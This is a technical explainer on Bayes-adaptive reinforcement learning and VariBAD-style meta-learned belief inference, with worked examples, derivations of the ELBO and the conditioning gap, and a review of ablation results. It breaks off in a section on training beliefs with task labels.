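# Meta-learned belief inference for approximately Bayes-optimal exploration: VariBAD, HyperX and their successors

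## The decision problem of an agent that does not know its task

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act by trial and error, using reward. Its methods usually start each new problem from scratch and need many trials. Meta-learned belief inference moves most of those trials to an earlier training phase, in which the agent practices on many related tasks. It learns to infer from a few observations which task it currently faces, and how to act while it is still unsure.

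*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019), short for variational Bayes-adaptive deep RL, introduced an agent of this kind, and its journal version (Zintgraf, Schulze and colleagues, 2021) extended the experiments. HyperX, a 2021 follow-up, adds extra rewards during training for problems where the agent would otherwise seldom find anything worth learning from. Both aim at an older ideal, the Bayes-optimal policy, which earns the most on average over all the tasks the agent might meet when it does not know at the start which one it faces. This policy is simple to define but intractable to compute for nearly every problem of interest.

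### Tasks, policies and returns

Researchers model a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $T$ that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward rule $R$ that assigns a number to each step. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. An episode is a run of $H$ steps from a starting state, where $H$ is called the horizon. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. An agent that knows $T$ and $R$ can in principle calculate the best policy without trying any actions.

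For example, an agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered −2 to 2. It starts on cell 0 and at each step moves one cell left, moves one cell right or stays put. One of the two end cells is the goal. Every step that ends on the goal gives a reward of 1, and all other steps give 0. The two possible goal positions define two MDPs, which share their states, actions and transition rule and differ only in the reward rule. A fair coin flip decides which MDP the agent faces, and the agent does not see the result.

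The coin toss defines a task distribution, $p(M)$, which produces MDPs that share some features and differ in others. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) gives the example of a robot cook. Kitchens are similar but differ in layout and appliances, and learning to cook from scratch in a customer's home would take too long and might be dangerous. So the robot first trains on many kitchens, which is meta-training, and is then tested on new ones from the same distribution, which is meta-testing. There are two ways to score it on the new kitchens. One allows a few episodes of free exploration and counts only the rewards earned afterwards, while the other counts every reward from the first step. The survey notes that free episodes encourage riskier exploration, since mistakes made in them don't lower the score. VariBAD uses the second score, called the online return,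 under which each step the agent spends exploring leaves one fewer for earning reward.

### Belief as part of the state

Before its first step in a new task, the agent knows only the task distribution, which is its prior. Each observation then shifts probability, by Bayes' rule, towards the tasks that made the observation more likely. The agent's belief $b_t$ is the resulting posterior over tasks after $t$ steps. In the corridor, a single number describes this belief, the probability that the goal is at 2. It starts at ½, stays there while the agent moves among the three middle cells, where neither task gives any reward, and jumps to 0 or 1 as soon as the agent reaches an end.

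The best action depends on where the agent is and on what it believes, so both belong in the state. The pair $(s, b)$ is a hyper-state, and the decision problem over hyper-states is the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, or BAMDP. In the notation of Zintgraf and colleagues, lightly adapted, its transition rule is

$$T^+(s_{t+1}, b_{t+1} \mid s_t, b_t, a_t, r_{t+1}) = \mathbb{E}_{b_t}\big[T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\big]\;\delta\big(b_{t+1} = p(R, T \mid \tau_{:t+1})\big),$$

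where $\tau_{:t+1}$ is everything the agent has experienced up to step $t+1$. The expectation covers the physical move. The agent does not know the true $T$, so the formula averages the probabilities that the candidate tasks assign to the next state, each with the weight it has in the belief. The $\delta$ term covers the change of belief. Once the new state and reward are in, Bayes' rule leaves exactly one possible new belief, and no further chance enters.

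*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) works through the case of a finite MDP with known rewards and unknown transitions. The agent can then represent its belief as a table of counts. It estimates the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$ by dividing the number of times that has happened by the number of times it has taken $a$ in $s$, after adding notional counts from the prior to both numbers. After each transition, the Bayes update adds one to that transition's count.

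The reward of the BAMDP is an expectation as well:

$$R^+ = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim b_{t+1}}\big[R_M(s, a, s')\big],$$

where action $a$ has taken the agent from $s$ to $s'$ and $R_M$ is the reward rule of the candidate task $M$. The definition looks odd at first. It makes reward a function of belief, as if an agent could earn more by believing something pleasant. It cannot, because the prior and the history between them fix the belief, and the agent can change it only by acting and seeing what comes back. The quantity inside the expectation is still the reward that the task pays. Dorfman (2020), in *Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, puts the connection as a proposition: draw a task from the prior and let the agent act in it, and the probability of the next reward, given the history so far, equals its expected probability under the current belief. The plain reward from the drawn task is therefore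 a fair sample of the belief-dependent one. A learning algorithm can use it as it stands and never has to compute $R^+$.

Dorfman takes the expectation under $b_t$, the belief before the update, where Zintgraf and colleagues use $b_{t+1}$. The expected return is the same either way. In the corridor, an agent that steps onto cell 2 for the first time gets ½ by Dorfman's formula whatever it finds there. By the other formula, it gets 1 if the goal is there and 0 if not, which averages to ½. If only the transition rule is unknown, this choice does not arise, and Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, carry the original reward over. The agent receives no reward for information itself in any of these versions.

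A BAMDP is a special case of a partially observable MDP, a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. In a BAMDP, the hidden part is the identity of the task, which stays the same for as long as the agent remains in that task. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the hyper-state as a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the agent has $s$ and $b$, nothing else in its history can improve its choice. An agent in the corridor may go right from cell 1 at one moment and left from the same cell a little later. Its policy is history-dependent when defined on cells but is an ordinary Markov policy when defined on hyper-states. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (2019) makes this point in general form.

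The standard machinery for MDPs therefore applies. Write $V_k(s, b)$ for the best expected return with $k$ steps to go. Then $V_0 = 0$ and

$$V_k(s, b) = \max_a \; \mathbb{E}_{s', r \sim b}\big[\, r + \gamma\, V_{k-1}(s', b')\,\big],$$

where $b'$ is the belief after the agent has seen $s'$ and $r$. A policy that picks the maximising action in every hyper-state is Bayes-optimal. It explores, but only as far as the exploring pays for itself in the time left. An agent that knows the task from the start does at least as well, so its return is an upper bound. Guez and colleagues mention one case where the two are equal, that of a prior with all its weight on the true task, which leaves nothing to find out.

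The time left can span several episodes. The agent may stay in one task for $N$ episodes, going back to the start after each but keeping its belief. The horizon of the BAMDP is then $H^+ = N \times H$, and an agent that plans over $H^+$ can accept a poor first episode to do better in later ones.

### The corridor, worked through

The agent has one episode of eight steps, without discounting. An informed agent walks straight to the goal and reaches it on the second step. It receives a reward of 1 on that step and on each of the remaining six, for a return of 7.

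For the uninformed agent the belief takes only three values, and just 13 hyper-states can occur: the three middle cells with belief ½, and all five cells with belief 0 or 1. That is few enough to solve by hand. Once the goal's place is certain and it lies $d$ cells away, with $d$ at least 1, the best return from $k$ steps is $k - d + 1$, or nothing if that number is negative. Waiting or dithering on the middle cells only uses up steps, so the agent should head for one end, say the right; by symmetry the left is just as good. After two steps it stands on cell 2 with six steps to go. With probability ½ the second step paid, and the agent stays for a total of 7. With probability ½ it did not pay, the belief drops to 0, and the goal must be four cells away at −2. The agent turns round and collects $6 - 4 + 1 = 3$. The Bayes-optimal return is

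$$V_8(0, \tfrac{1}{2}) = \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 7 + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 3 = 5.$$

The usual shortcut is posterior sampling. The agent draws a task from its belief, acts for a whole episode as if that task were true, updates the belief on what it saw, and draws again. In the corridor, it walks to whichever end it has drawn and stays there. It earns 7 if the draw was right. Otherwise it stands on an empty cell for the rest of the episode and earns nothing, because the optimal policy for the drawn task does not account for the draw being wrong. The agent therefore averages 3.5 in the first episode. From the second episode on, it knows the goal and earns 7.

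| Average return in the first episode | 8 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Informed agent | 7 | 4 |
| Bayes-optimal agent | 5 | 2 |
| Posterior sampling | 3.5 | 2 |

If the episode is cut to five steps, the Bayes-optimal agent loses its advantage over posterior sampling. The informed agent now earns 4. The Bayes-optimal agent still walks to one end and earns 4 half the time. When it finds that end empty, it knows the goal is at the other end, but that end is four steps away and only three steps remain. Its average is therefore 2, the same as for posterior sampling. For any episode of $H \geq 5$ steps, the Bayes-optimal agent averages $H - 3$, which is 2 less than the informed agent, while posterior sampling averages $(H - 1)/2$, which is half of what the informed agent earns. Drawing a new task at every step does not help posterior sampling, because the agent then wanders at random over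 the middle cells until it hits an end. Its eight-step average is about 3.47.

A small change to the corridor shows the effect of the second horizon. Suppose every step that ends on the starting cell gives a reward of 0.6. In a single episode of five steps, the agent's best choice is to stay where it is, for a return of 3. Searching for the goal gives an average return of 2.6, even if the agent goes back to cell 0 after a wrong guess. If the agent has two episodes in the same task, so that $H^+ = 10$, staying put gives a total return of 6, while searching in the first episode and walking directly to the goal in the second gives an average of $2.6 + 4 = 6.6$. The agent should then search, because it loses 0.4 on average in the first episode but gains 1 in the second.

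In larger problems, posterior sampling can take much longer to catch up. Zintgraf and colleagues compare strategies on a grid where the goal may be in any cell of a block and each episode has 15 steps. The Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible cells in order and matches the informed agent from the second episode. Posterior sampling picks one possible cell at a time and takes the shortest route there, even through cells it has already ruled out, and it needs six episodes to catch up.

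Thompson sampling still has a good record in problems where the agent does not have to travel to test a hypothesis. Thompson devised it in 1933, and much of the theory concerns bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report a proof by Guha and Munagala that with two machines it picks the worse one at most twice as often, in expectation, as the optimal policy does. Strens extended the method to MDPs in 2000, where it is appealing because the agent only has to plan in one ordinary MDP at a time. But in the corridor, testing the other hypothesis requires walking four cells, and no policy that is optimal for a single known task includes that walk.

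### From Bellman to Duff

The idea of treating knowledge as part of the state dates from the 1950s. Zintgraf and colleagues trace the Bayesian formulation to Bellman (1956). Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, credit Bellman and Kalaba (1959) with a dynamic programming algorithm whose state combines the physical state with an "information pattern" that summarises the past information relevant to the transitions. Control engineers, following Feldbaum, called the same tension between steering a system and probing it "dual control".

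According to van Hee's (1978) monograph on the control of Markov chains with incompletely known transitions, Bellman noticed that judging a strategy by its average over a prior turns a problem with an unknown transition law into an equivalent problem with a completely known one. The new problem has a larger state space, the product of the original states and all probability distributions over the unknown parameter, which is essentially infinite even when the original has two states. A general proof came later, and van Hee credits Hinderer (1970) with the first systematic one, for countable sets of states and actions.

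Two doctoral theses developed the approach in the meantime. Silver's *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards* (1963) dropped the assumption, common to most earlier studies, that the transition probabilities and rewards are known exactly. Martin's *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* (1967) began as a 1965 MIT thesis and is the reference that the VariBAD papers still cite. Martin studied solution by successive approximation, but according to van Hee, even his examples with only two states and two actions were very time-consuming. In 1973, Satia and Lave still counted four states and two actions as "moderate-size".

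Duff and Barto brought the problem into reinforcement learning in the 1990s. They consider a process with two states and two actions, in which the agent does not know the probability of staying in the current state for any of the four state-action pairs. A beta distribution with two parameters describes the uncertainty about each probability, so a hyper-state consists of the current state and eight numbers, one of which changes at every step. Duff and Barto also discuss planning as if the mean of the belief were the truth, to save computation. Cozzolino and colleagues had warned in 1965 that this heuristic does not trade off immediate gain against information, so a good policy that looks bad at first may never be tried. Later papers cite Duff's (2002) dissertation on computational procedures, *Optimal learning*, for the Bayes-adaptive MDP under that name.

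### Three obstacles and a proposal

For most interesting problems, Zintgraf and colleagues call the exact solution of a BAMDP "hopelessly intractable", and they give three reasons.

One difficulty is that the designer typically does not know how to parameterise the unknown reward and transition rules. The corridor had two candidate tasks, and a table of counts works for a finite set of states. Neither option is available for a walking robot with continuous joint angles, and without a family of candidate tasks, the designer cannot define a prior.

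Even with such a family, the belief update may be intractable. Bayes' rule divides by the total probability of the observation under all candidate tasks, which in general is an integral over the whole family. For a few pairs of prior and model, including some with beta or Dirichlet priors, the update only requires adding to a count, but most pairs have no closed-form update.

Even with the correct posterior, the agent still has to plan. The number of hyper-states grows exponentially with the horizon, which Bellman called the "problem of the expanding grid". Ghavamzadeh and colleagues give the number reachable at depth $t$ as $|S|^t$ when every state can follow every other, which is about 95 trillion for five states and twenty steps. Backward induction, the method used to solve the corridor example, is feasible only for small horizons. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field,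 still describes the Bellman equation of the BAMDP as computationally intractable.

One exception is the bandit with discounted rewards, for which Gittins showed in 1979 that it is exactly Bayes-optimal to compute an index for each machine separately and always play the machine with the highest index. For MDPs, sampling can approximate the Bayes-optimal solution. The algorithm of Guez and colleagues samples a candidate MDP from the current belief, simulates an episode in it, and repeats this many times while building a search tree. To save computation, it fills in only the transition probabilities that the simulation needs. As the number of simulations goes to infinity, the values at the root converge to the Bayes-optimal ones. On a standard maze problem with a planning limit of 1.5 seconds per step, it collected an average reward of 965, against 241 for an earlier tree search of the same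 family. But it needs an explicit prior from which it can sample models given the history, and it has to run a new search before every action.

Meta-training may avoid all three obstacles. It requires only tasks sampled from the distribution, as Beck and colleagues point out, so nobody has to write down the prior. The VariBAD paper proposes using those samples to learn a model of rewards and transitions, the belief update, and a policy that acts on the belief. All the heavy computation then happens during meta-training, and the agent does no planning in a new task.

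Two standard tools make this possible, recurrent networks and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A recurrent network is a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of memory from each step to the next. A belief update has the same structure, since it combines the old belief with a new observation to produce a new belief, and VariBAD's encoder is a recurrent network. The KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution $q$ differs from another, $p$, as the average of $\log(q/p)$ under $q$. It is zero when the two agree and grows as $q$ puts more weight where $p$ has little. In the corridor, the divergence of the new belief from the old one is zero for every step among the middle cells and $\log 2$, or one bit, for the step that reveals the goal.

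The designer gives up certainty about the result. Backward induction on 13 hyper-states produces a provably Bayes-optimal policy, but a learned belief may be wrong, and a policy trained on a wrong belief may explore badly with no outward sign of the cause.

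## How the belief about the task is learned

VariBAD does not hold a belief over transition and reward rules directly. Written as neural networks, such rules can have millions of parameters, and a distribution over all of them would be hard to update and hard to hand to a policy. Zintgraf and colleagues assume instead that all tasks share one reward model and one transition model, and that a short vector $m$ accounts for whatever differs between them:

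$$R_i(r_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \approx R(r_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t+1};\, m_i), \qquad T_i(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) \approx T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t;\, m_i).$$

The index $i$ stands for the task. In the corridor, $m$ could be a single number, positive for a goal on the right and negative for a goal on the left. The training tasks aren't labelled with these values, so the agent has to learn a code for tasks and, at the same time, how to infer that code from experience.

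VariBAD learns the belief with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of neural networks. An encoder turns data into a probability distribution over a short code, and a decoder learns to reconstruct the data from a sample of that code. VariBAD's encoder is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a type of recurrent network. After every step it takes in the new state and reward, and in some experiments the action, and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution over $m$ with independent coordinates. This Gaussian, $q_\phi(m \mid \tau_{:t})$, stands in for the exact belief $b_t$. Updating the belief in a new task therefore takes one pass through a network, an approach called amortised inference. Other sequence models can replace the GRU. For example, the planning agent VariBASeD also learns a variational belief but encodes the history with a state-space model (de Vries, He and colleagues,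 *Code underlying the publication*, 2026).

The decoder predicts the reward from a sample of $m$, a state, an action and the next state. It can also predict the next state from the other three inputs. In experiments with simulated robots, Zintgraf and colleagues trained the decoder to predict only rewards, even for a walker whose body parameters change from task to task, because that gave better performance. The decoder serves only to train the encoder, and the agent does not use it in new tasks.

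### Deriving the objective

Training should make the trajectories that the agent experiences probable under the learned model. Write $\tau$ for a complete trajectory of states and rewards over all $H^+$ steps, and $\tau_{:t}$ for the part up to step $t$. The model takes the actions as given, since the policy that chose them is not part of the environment. The quantity to maximise is the average of $\log p_\theta(\tau)$, where $\theta$ stands for the decoder's parameters, but computing it would require an integral over all values of $m$. VariBAD maximises a lower bound instead, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

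$$\begin{aligned}
\log p_\theta(\tau) &= \log \int p_\theta(\tau, m)\, \frac{q_\phi(m \mid \tau_{:t})}{q_\phi(m \mid \tau_{:t})}\, dm \\
&= \log \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\!\left[\frac{p_\theta(\tau, m)}{q_\phi(m \mid \tau_{:t})}\right] \\
&\geq \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\!\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(\tau, m)}{q_\phi(m \mid \tau_{:t})}\right] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\big[\log p_\theta(\tau \mid m) + \log p(m) - \log q_\phi(m \mid \tau_{:t})\big] \\
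&= \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\big[\log p_\theta(\tau \mid m)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(m \mid \tau_{:t}) \,\|\, p(m)\big) = \mathrm{ELBO}_t.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line integrates over $m$ and multiplies by the encoder's distribution divided by itself. The second rewrites the integral as an average under that distribution. The inequality is Jensen's, which applies because the logarithm is concave, so the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The fourth line splits the joint probability into decoder and prior, and the fifth combines the last two terms into a KL divergence.

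The bound has two parts. The reconstruction term is high when samples of $m$ let the decoder predict the trajectory well, and it breaks up into one prediction per step:

$$\log p_\theta(\tau \mid m) = \log p_\theta(s_0 \mid m) + \sum_{i=0}^{H^+-1} \big[\log p_\theta(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, m) + \log p_\theta(r_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, s_{i+1}, m)\big].$$

The KL term penalises the encoder for moving away from the prior. To pass gradients through the sampling step, the implementation computes $m$ as the mean plus the standard deviation times random noise (the reparameterisation trick). Training sums $\mathrm{ELBO}_t$ over every $t$, so the encoder is trained to infer the task from histories of every length. When the horizon is long, it uses a random subset of the steps to save computation.

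A standard VAE decodes the same data it encodes, whereas VariBAD encodes the first $t$ steps and decodes the whole trajectory, including later steps. These are available because the whole trajectory has been recorded before the training update. Decoding them is meant to make the belief useful for predicting states the agent has not yet visited, which exploration requires.

This asymmetry also changes what the bound rewards. The amount lost in the inequality is

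$$\log p_\theta(\tau) - \mathrm{ELBO}_t = \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(m \mid \tau_{:t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(m \mid \tau)\big).$$

A standard encoder can close the gap by matching the posterior on the right. In VariBAD, that posterior depends on the complete trajectory, but the encoder receives only the beginning. Trajectories with the same beginning but different endings have different target posteriors. The encoder must give the same output for all of these trajectories, so it cannot match them all.

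### The previous belief as the prior

The derivation holds for any prior $p(m)$ that does not depend on the trajectory, and the obvious choice is a standard Gaussian, $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$. VariBAD uses that distribution only at the start of a task. At every later step, the prior in the KL term is the encoder's own previous output, so the penalty becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(m \mid \tau_{:t}) \,\|\, q_\phi(m \mid \tau_{:t-1})\big).$$

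This follows Bayesian filtering, in which the posterior after one observation serves as the prior for the next. *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks* (de Vries, He et al., 2025) also describes using the previous approximate posterior in the penalty as a common practical choice. In its more general formulation, the penalty should refer to the true posterior, but that is unavailable.

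The choice of prior affects how much the KL term penalises certainty. Suppose the agent has found the goal and one coordinate of $m$ has mean 0 and variance 0.01. Its KL divergence from a standard Gaussian is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.01 - 1 + \ln 100) \approx 1.8$. A fixed standard Gaussian prior adds this penalty to the loss at every remaining step, even though the belief no longer changes. If the prior is instead the previous belief, there is a penalty only at steps where the belief changes.

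VariBAD only partly resembles a Bayesian filter. A filter multiplies the old belief by the likelihood of the latest observation, whereas each of VariBAD's ELBO terms scores the entire trajectory again, including observations that already shaped the previous belief. Strictly, the terms in the sum are therefore not lower bounds on one fixed log-likelihood.

Zintgraf and colleagues let the gradient of the KL penalty flow through both beliefs, so training adjusts the earlier belief as well as the later one. If the later beliefs are held fixed and the penalty is averaged over everything that might happen at the next step, the earlier belief that minimises this average is the mixture of the possible later beliefs, each weighted by its probability. An exact Bayesian belief equals this mixture, since a Bayesian agent cannot expect its own belief to shift in a particular direction. A Gaussian cannot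 in general equal such a mixture, but the best Gaussian has the mixture's mean and variance. The KL penalty therefore pushes early beliefs to be wide enough to cover the beliefs that may follow.

### Decoded beliefs in a gridworld

The simplest test is the grid from the earlier comparison with posterior sampling, which has 5 by 5 cells. The agent starts at the bottom left, and the goal is in a random cell that is not close to the start. The agent can move in four directions or stay, and its moves always succeed. A step that ends on the goal gives a reward of 1 and every other step gives −0.1. Training covers four 15-step episodes with the same goal, for a BAMDP horizon of 60. (The main text of the 2020 conference paper prints the product of 4 and 15 as 45, and its appendix has the correct figure.)

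The latent variable has five coordinates, so the belief consists of ten numbers, five means and five variances. These are hard for a person to interpret, but the decoder turns them into 25 probabilities, one for each cell, that the cell gives the reward. Zintgraf and colleagues train the decoder with binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions. The decoder does not predict movement, because movement is the same in every task.

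In an example the authors describe as hand-picked but representative, the decoder at first assigns a positive probability to every cell where the goal could be. As the agent crosses empty cells, their probabilities fall to about zero, while those of unvisited cells stay higher. When the agent finds the goal, the probability for that cell rises to one and the others drop to zero. The five variances also drop close to zero, and the means settle at fixed values. The belief then remains stable, even when the agent runs for two more episodes than it was trained on. The agent's search is close to Bayes-optimal.

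The variances of the belief rise slightly before the agent finds the goal. Zintgraf and colleagues take this as a sign that a standard Gaussian may not be the best starting belief, and they suggest learning the starting belief too.

Beliefs about continuous tasks are harder to display. For a simulated cheetah that must run either left or right, the paper plots the raw means and variances of the latent. Both adapt within a few steps, and the coordinates swap signs between the two tasks. To show which task the agent considers likely, the paper proposes training another network, used only for analysis, to predict the true task from the latent.

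### Changing the decoding target, the KL term and the latent size

The 2021 journal version tests these design choices by changing them one at a time. It uses the gridworld and two tasks with continuous movement, PointRobot and AntGoal. In PointRobot, a point must find a goal on a semicircle and gets a reward only near the goal. In AntGoal, a four-legged robot must walk to an unknown position. Each setting has 15 training runs on the gridworld, 20 on PointRobot and only 5 on AntGoal.

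Decoding only the past, as a standard VAE would, lowers performance. In the gridworld, the decoder then predicts no reward anywhere until the agent has found the goal. This is correct for visited cells but wrong for unvisited ones, since one of them holds the goal. The loss doesn't include unvisited cells, so training does not correct the error. Decoding only the next step also lowers performance, and the gridworld belief then contains only low probabilities for cells that the agent might reach immediately.

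Decoding only the future gives good returns but an inaccurate belief. The decoder assigns high probability to unvisited cells, as it should, but also to some cells that the agent has already found empty. The agent rarely revisits empty cells, so the loss does little to correct these errors. Decoding the complete trajectory removes them. Since the policy did well even with these errors, good returns are weak evidence of an accurate belief.

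For the KL term, Zintgraf and colleagues compare four versions:

| KL term | Returns | Latent belief in the gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Previous belief as prior (default) | Good in all three environments | Variance shrinks during the search and collapses at the goal |
| Fixed standard Gaussian | Good, except clearly worse on PointRobot | Variance rises sharply after the agent finds the goal |
| Previous belief, gradient through the new belief only | Much worse in all three | Inflexible |
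| No KL term | Slightly worse | Variance collapses entirely |

The rise in variance under a fixed prior fits the penalty calculation above, because the penalty keeps pulling the belief back towards its initial uncertainty after the search ends. On PointRobot, the authors suspect that a fixed prior makes it harder to rule out stretches of the semicircle that gave no reward. Without a KL term, the encoder can map each history to its own point in the latent space, with no variance, which the authors interpret as overfitting.

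The third version differs from the default only in that no gradient flows through the earlier belief, and it performs worst. The paper does not explain why. One plausible reason is the mixture property. Without that gradient, the KL term keeps each new belief close to the previous one but does not widen early beliefs to cover later ones.

The size of $m$ makes little difference above a low minimum. One or two coordinates are too few in the gridworld and AntGoal, but every larger size gives decent results. Using 1,000 coordinates in the gridworld and 300 in AntGoal, the most that fitted on the graphics card, reduced performance only slightly. A designer who does not know how many numbers describe a task can therefore choose a larger $m$ than the task may need.

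### Whether the best encoder follows Bayes' rule

The decoded beliefs look right in the gridworld, but a plot cannot settle whether the objective has the true posterior as its optimum. The VariBAD papers do not work this out, and it takes only a few lines. Suppose that the prior $p(m)$ is fixed and that the decoder is fixed and correct. At step $t$ the encoder must choose one distribution $q$ for all the ways in which the trajectory may continue. Let

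$$g(m) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\tau \mid m) \,\big|\, \tau_{:t}\big]$$

be the average reconstruction score of $m$ over these continuations. The average ELBO is then

$$\mathbb{E}_q[g(m)] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \log Z - \mathrm{KL}\!\left(q \,\Big\|\, \frac{p(m)\, e^{g(m)}}{Z}\right), \qquad Z = \int p(m)\, e^{g(m)}\, dm.$$

Only the KL divergence on the right depends on $q$, and it is smallest when its two arguments are equal. The best encoder output is therefore

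$$q^*(m) \propto p(m)\, \exp\!\big(\mathbb{E}[\log p(\tau \mid m) \mid \tau_{:t}]\big).$$

The trajectory consists of a past, which the encoder has, and a future, which it does not. Separating them gives

$$q^*(m) \propto \underbrace{p(m)\, p(\tau_{:t} \mid m)}_{\text{Bayes' rule}} \;\times\; \exp\!\big(\mathbb{E}[\log p(\text{future} \mid \tau_{:t}, m) \mid \tau_{:t}]\big).$$

The second factor is not part of Bayes' rule. It reduces the weight of any task whose predictions would, on average, be poor across the futures of all the tasks still possible.

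For example, suppose tasks A and B are equally likely and differ only in the chance of a signal at each step, which is 0.9 under A and 0.5 under B. The agent has seen nothing informative yet, so the true belief in A is 0.5 and the overall chance of a signal at any later step is 0.7. The average log-probability of one future observation is $0.7 \ln 0.9 + 0.3 \ln 0.1 \approx -0.765$ under A, and $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.693$ under B. A scores worse because its predictions are more confident, which lowers its score sharply if B is true. Each future step to be decoded multiplies the odds of A by $e^{-0.0714} \approx 0.93$.

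| Future steps to decode | 0 | 1 | 10 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best encoder's weight on A | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| True belief in A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The best encoder shifts too far in response to early evidence, so it can overestimate A as well as underestimate it. If the signal appears at the first step and ten more steps remain, the true belief in A rises to 0.64 and the encoder's weight on A rises to 0.76. If the signal does not appear, the true belief falls to 0.17 and the encoder's weight falls to about 0.005.

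*Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* (Bayer, Soelch and colleagues, 2021) proves the general result, without reference to VariBAD. When an encoder lacks part of the data that the decoder must explain, the true belief is an average, or mixture, of the posteriors that the complete data might produce, but the ELBO's optimum is a normalised product of those posteriors. A mixture keeps some weight on any value of $m$ that at least one possible future supports, whereas a product can exclude a value because a single possible future makes it unlikely. Bayer and colleagues call the resulting loss the conditioning gap. Neither a larger network nor a more flexible family of distributions closes it.

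The paper illustrates this with a model in which an observation $x$ equals $a z$ plus noise of variance 0.1, the latent $z$ has a standard Gaussian prior, and the encoder has no data. The correct belief about $z$ is then the prior, with variance 1, but for $a^2 = 0.9$, the value that reproduces the data, the encoder's optimal variance is 0.1. (The paper's formula implies an even smaller variance, which does not fit the stated noise.) The paper also shows that $a^2 = 0.9$ is no longer optimal if the system learns the decoder with the same objective. In this extreme case, the ELBO is highest at $a = 0$, where the decoder ignores the latent.

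The remedy is to give the encoder everything that the true posterior depends on. On handwritten digits presented row by row, this improved the lower bound on the log-likelihood from about −99 to −88. An agent cannot do this while acting, because its encoder would need future data. The gap vanishes when the missing data would add no information about the latent, for instance once the agent has found the goal. It matters most while the agent is still exploring.

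According to the formula for $q^*$, decoding only the past would give the exact posterior if the decoder were correct, the prior fixed and the KL term at full weight, because the second factor disappears. Yet in the ablations, decoding only the past was one of the worst settings. This is because VariBAD has to learn its decoder. A decoder trained only on the past may learn little about what unvisited cells contain, and an exact posterior under such a model is of little use. Decoding the future yields a better model of the tasks but distorts the belief over them.

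But a learned decoder can make up for part of the distortion. It may reserve a region of the latent space for when the agent is undecided between A and B, and predict a signal there with probability 0.7, which is exactly right. With ten steps to decode, this decoder scores −6.1 on the first ELBO term, higher than the −7.2 that the correct two-task decoder gets with its best encoder. The latent variable would then encode what the agent knows so far, and its variance would no longer measure uncertainty about the task.

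The decoder has to do something like this in the gridworld. If each $m$ stood for one goal cell and the decoder were certain of the rewards, every candidate would score minus infinity as long as some future revealed the goal elsewhere. The gridworld's settings also multiply the KL term by 0.01, so the encoder incurs little penalty for moving $m$ around. With a fixed decoder, this coefficient would multiply $g(m)$ by 100, and a single future step would push the weight on A below 0.001. The derivation doesn't determine how far the trained system departs from the fixed-decoder optimum, which has to be measured.

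The paper reports that its gridworld predictions "are not perfectly calibrated" and that the model generally predicts slightly higher probabilities than the true posterior. This is compatible with the derivation but does not confirm it, because imperfect training or the way the loss counts steps could have the same result. Suppose an unvisited cell holds the goal with probability 0.1. If it does, the agent will spend 20 later steps there, and if not, it will cross the cell once. On average the loss then contains 2 steps with a reward and 0.9 without, so the best single prediction for the cell is $2/2.9 \approx 0.69$. This is also too high, but these rough numbers give a much larger excess than the slight one reported.

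A distorted belief need not harm behaviour. In the example of tasks A and B, the encoder's weight on A rises whenever the true belief in A does, so a policy given the number of remaining steps could learn to act just as well on the distorted weight. Calibration matters more when a person reads the decoded map or an algorithm samples tasks from the belief, because both treat its probabilities as accurate.

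Where the true posterior is unknown, one can still check whether a learned belief has some of its properties. De Vries and colleagues track the entropy of the belief, a measure of its spread, which should fall gradually, and the KL divergence between consecutive beliefs, which should approach zero. On a five-armed bandit and a 5 by 5 gridworld, agents with a trained variational belief passed both checks. For recurrent agents trained without a variational belief, the researchers estimated a distribution around the memory state after training. Its entropy fell steadily while the consecutive divergences grew, so these agents became more confident without settling on an answer. The checks are necessary but not sufficient, since the overconfident beliefs about A and B also narrow and settle as evidence comes in and would pass both.

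### Training the belief on task labels

There is a more direct way to learn the posterior if the designer knows which task each training episode came from. Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, point out that this information is usually available at no cost, because the researcher wrote the task distribution. Their belief network reads the history and predicts a label $w$, such as the position of the goal. It minimises the log loss

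$$\mathbb{E}_{p(w \mid \tau_{:t})}\big[-\log b_\theta(w \mid \tau_{:t})\big].$$

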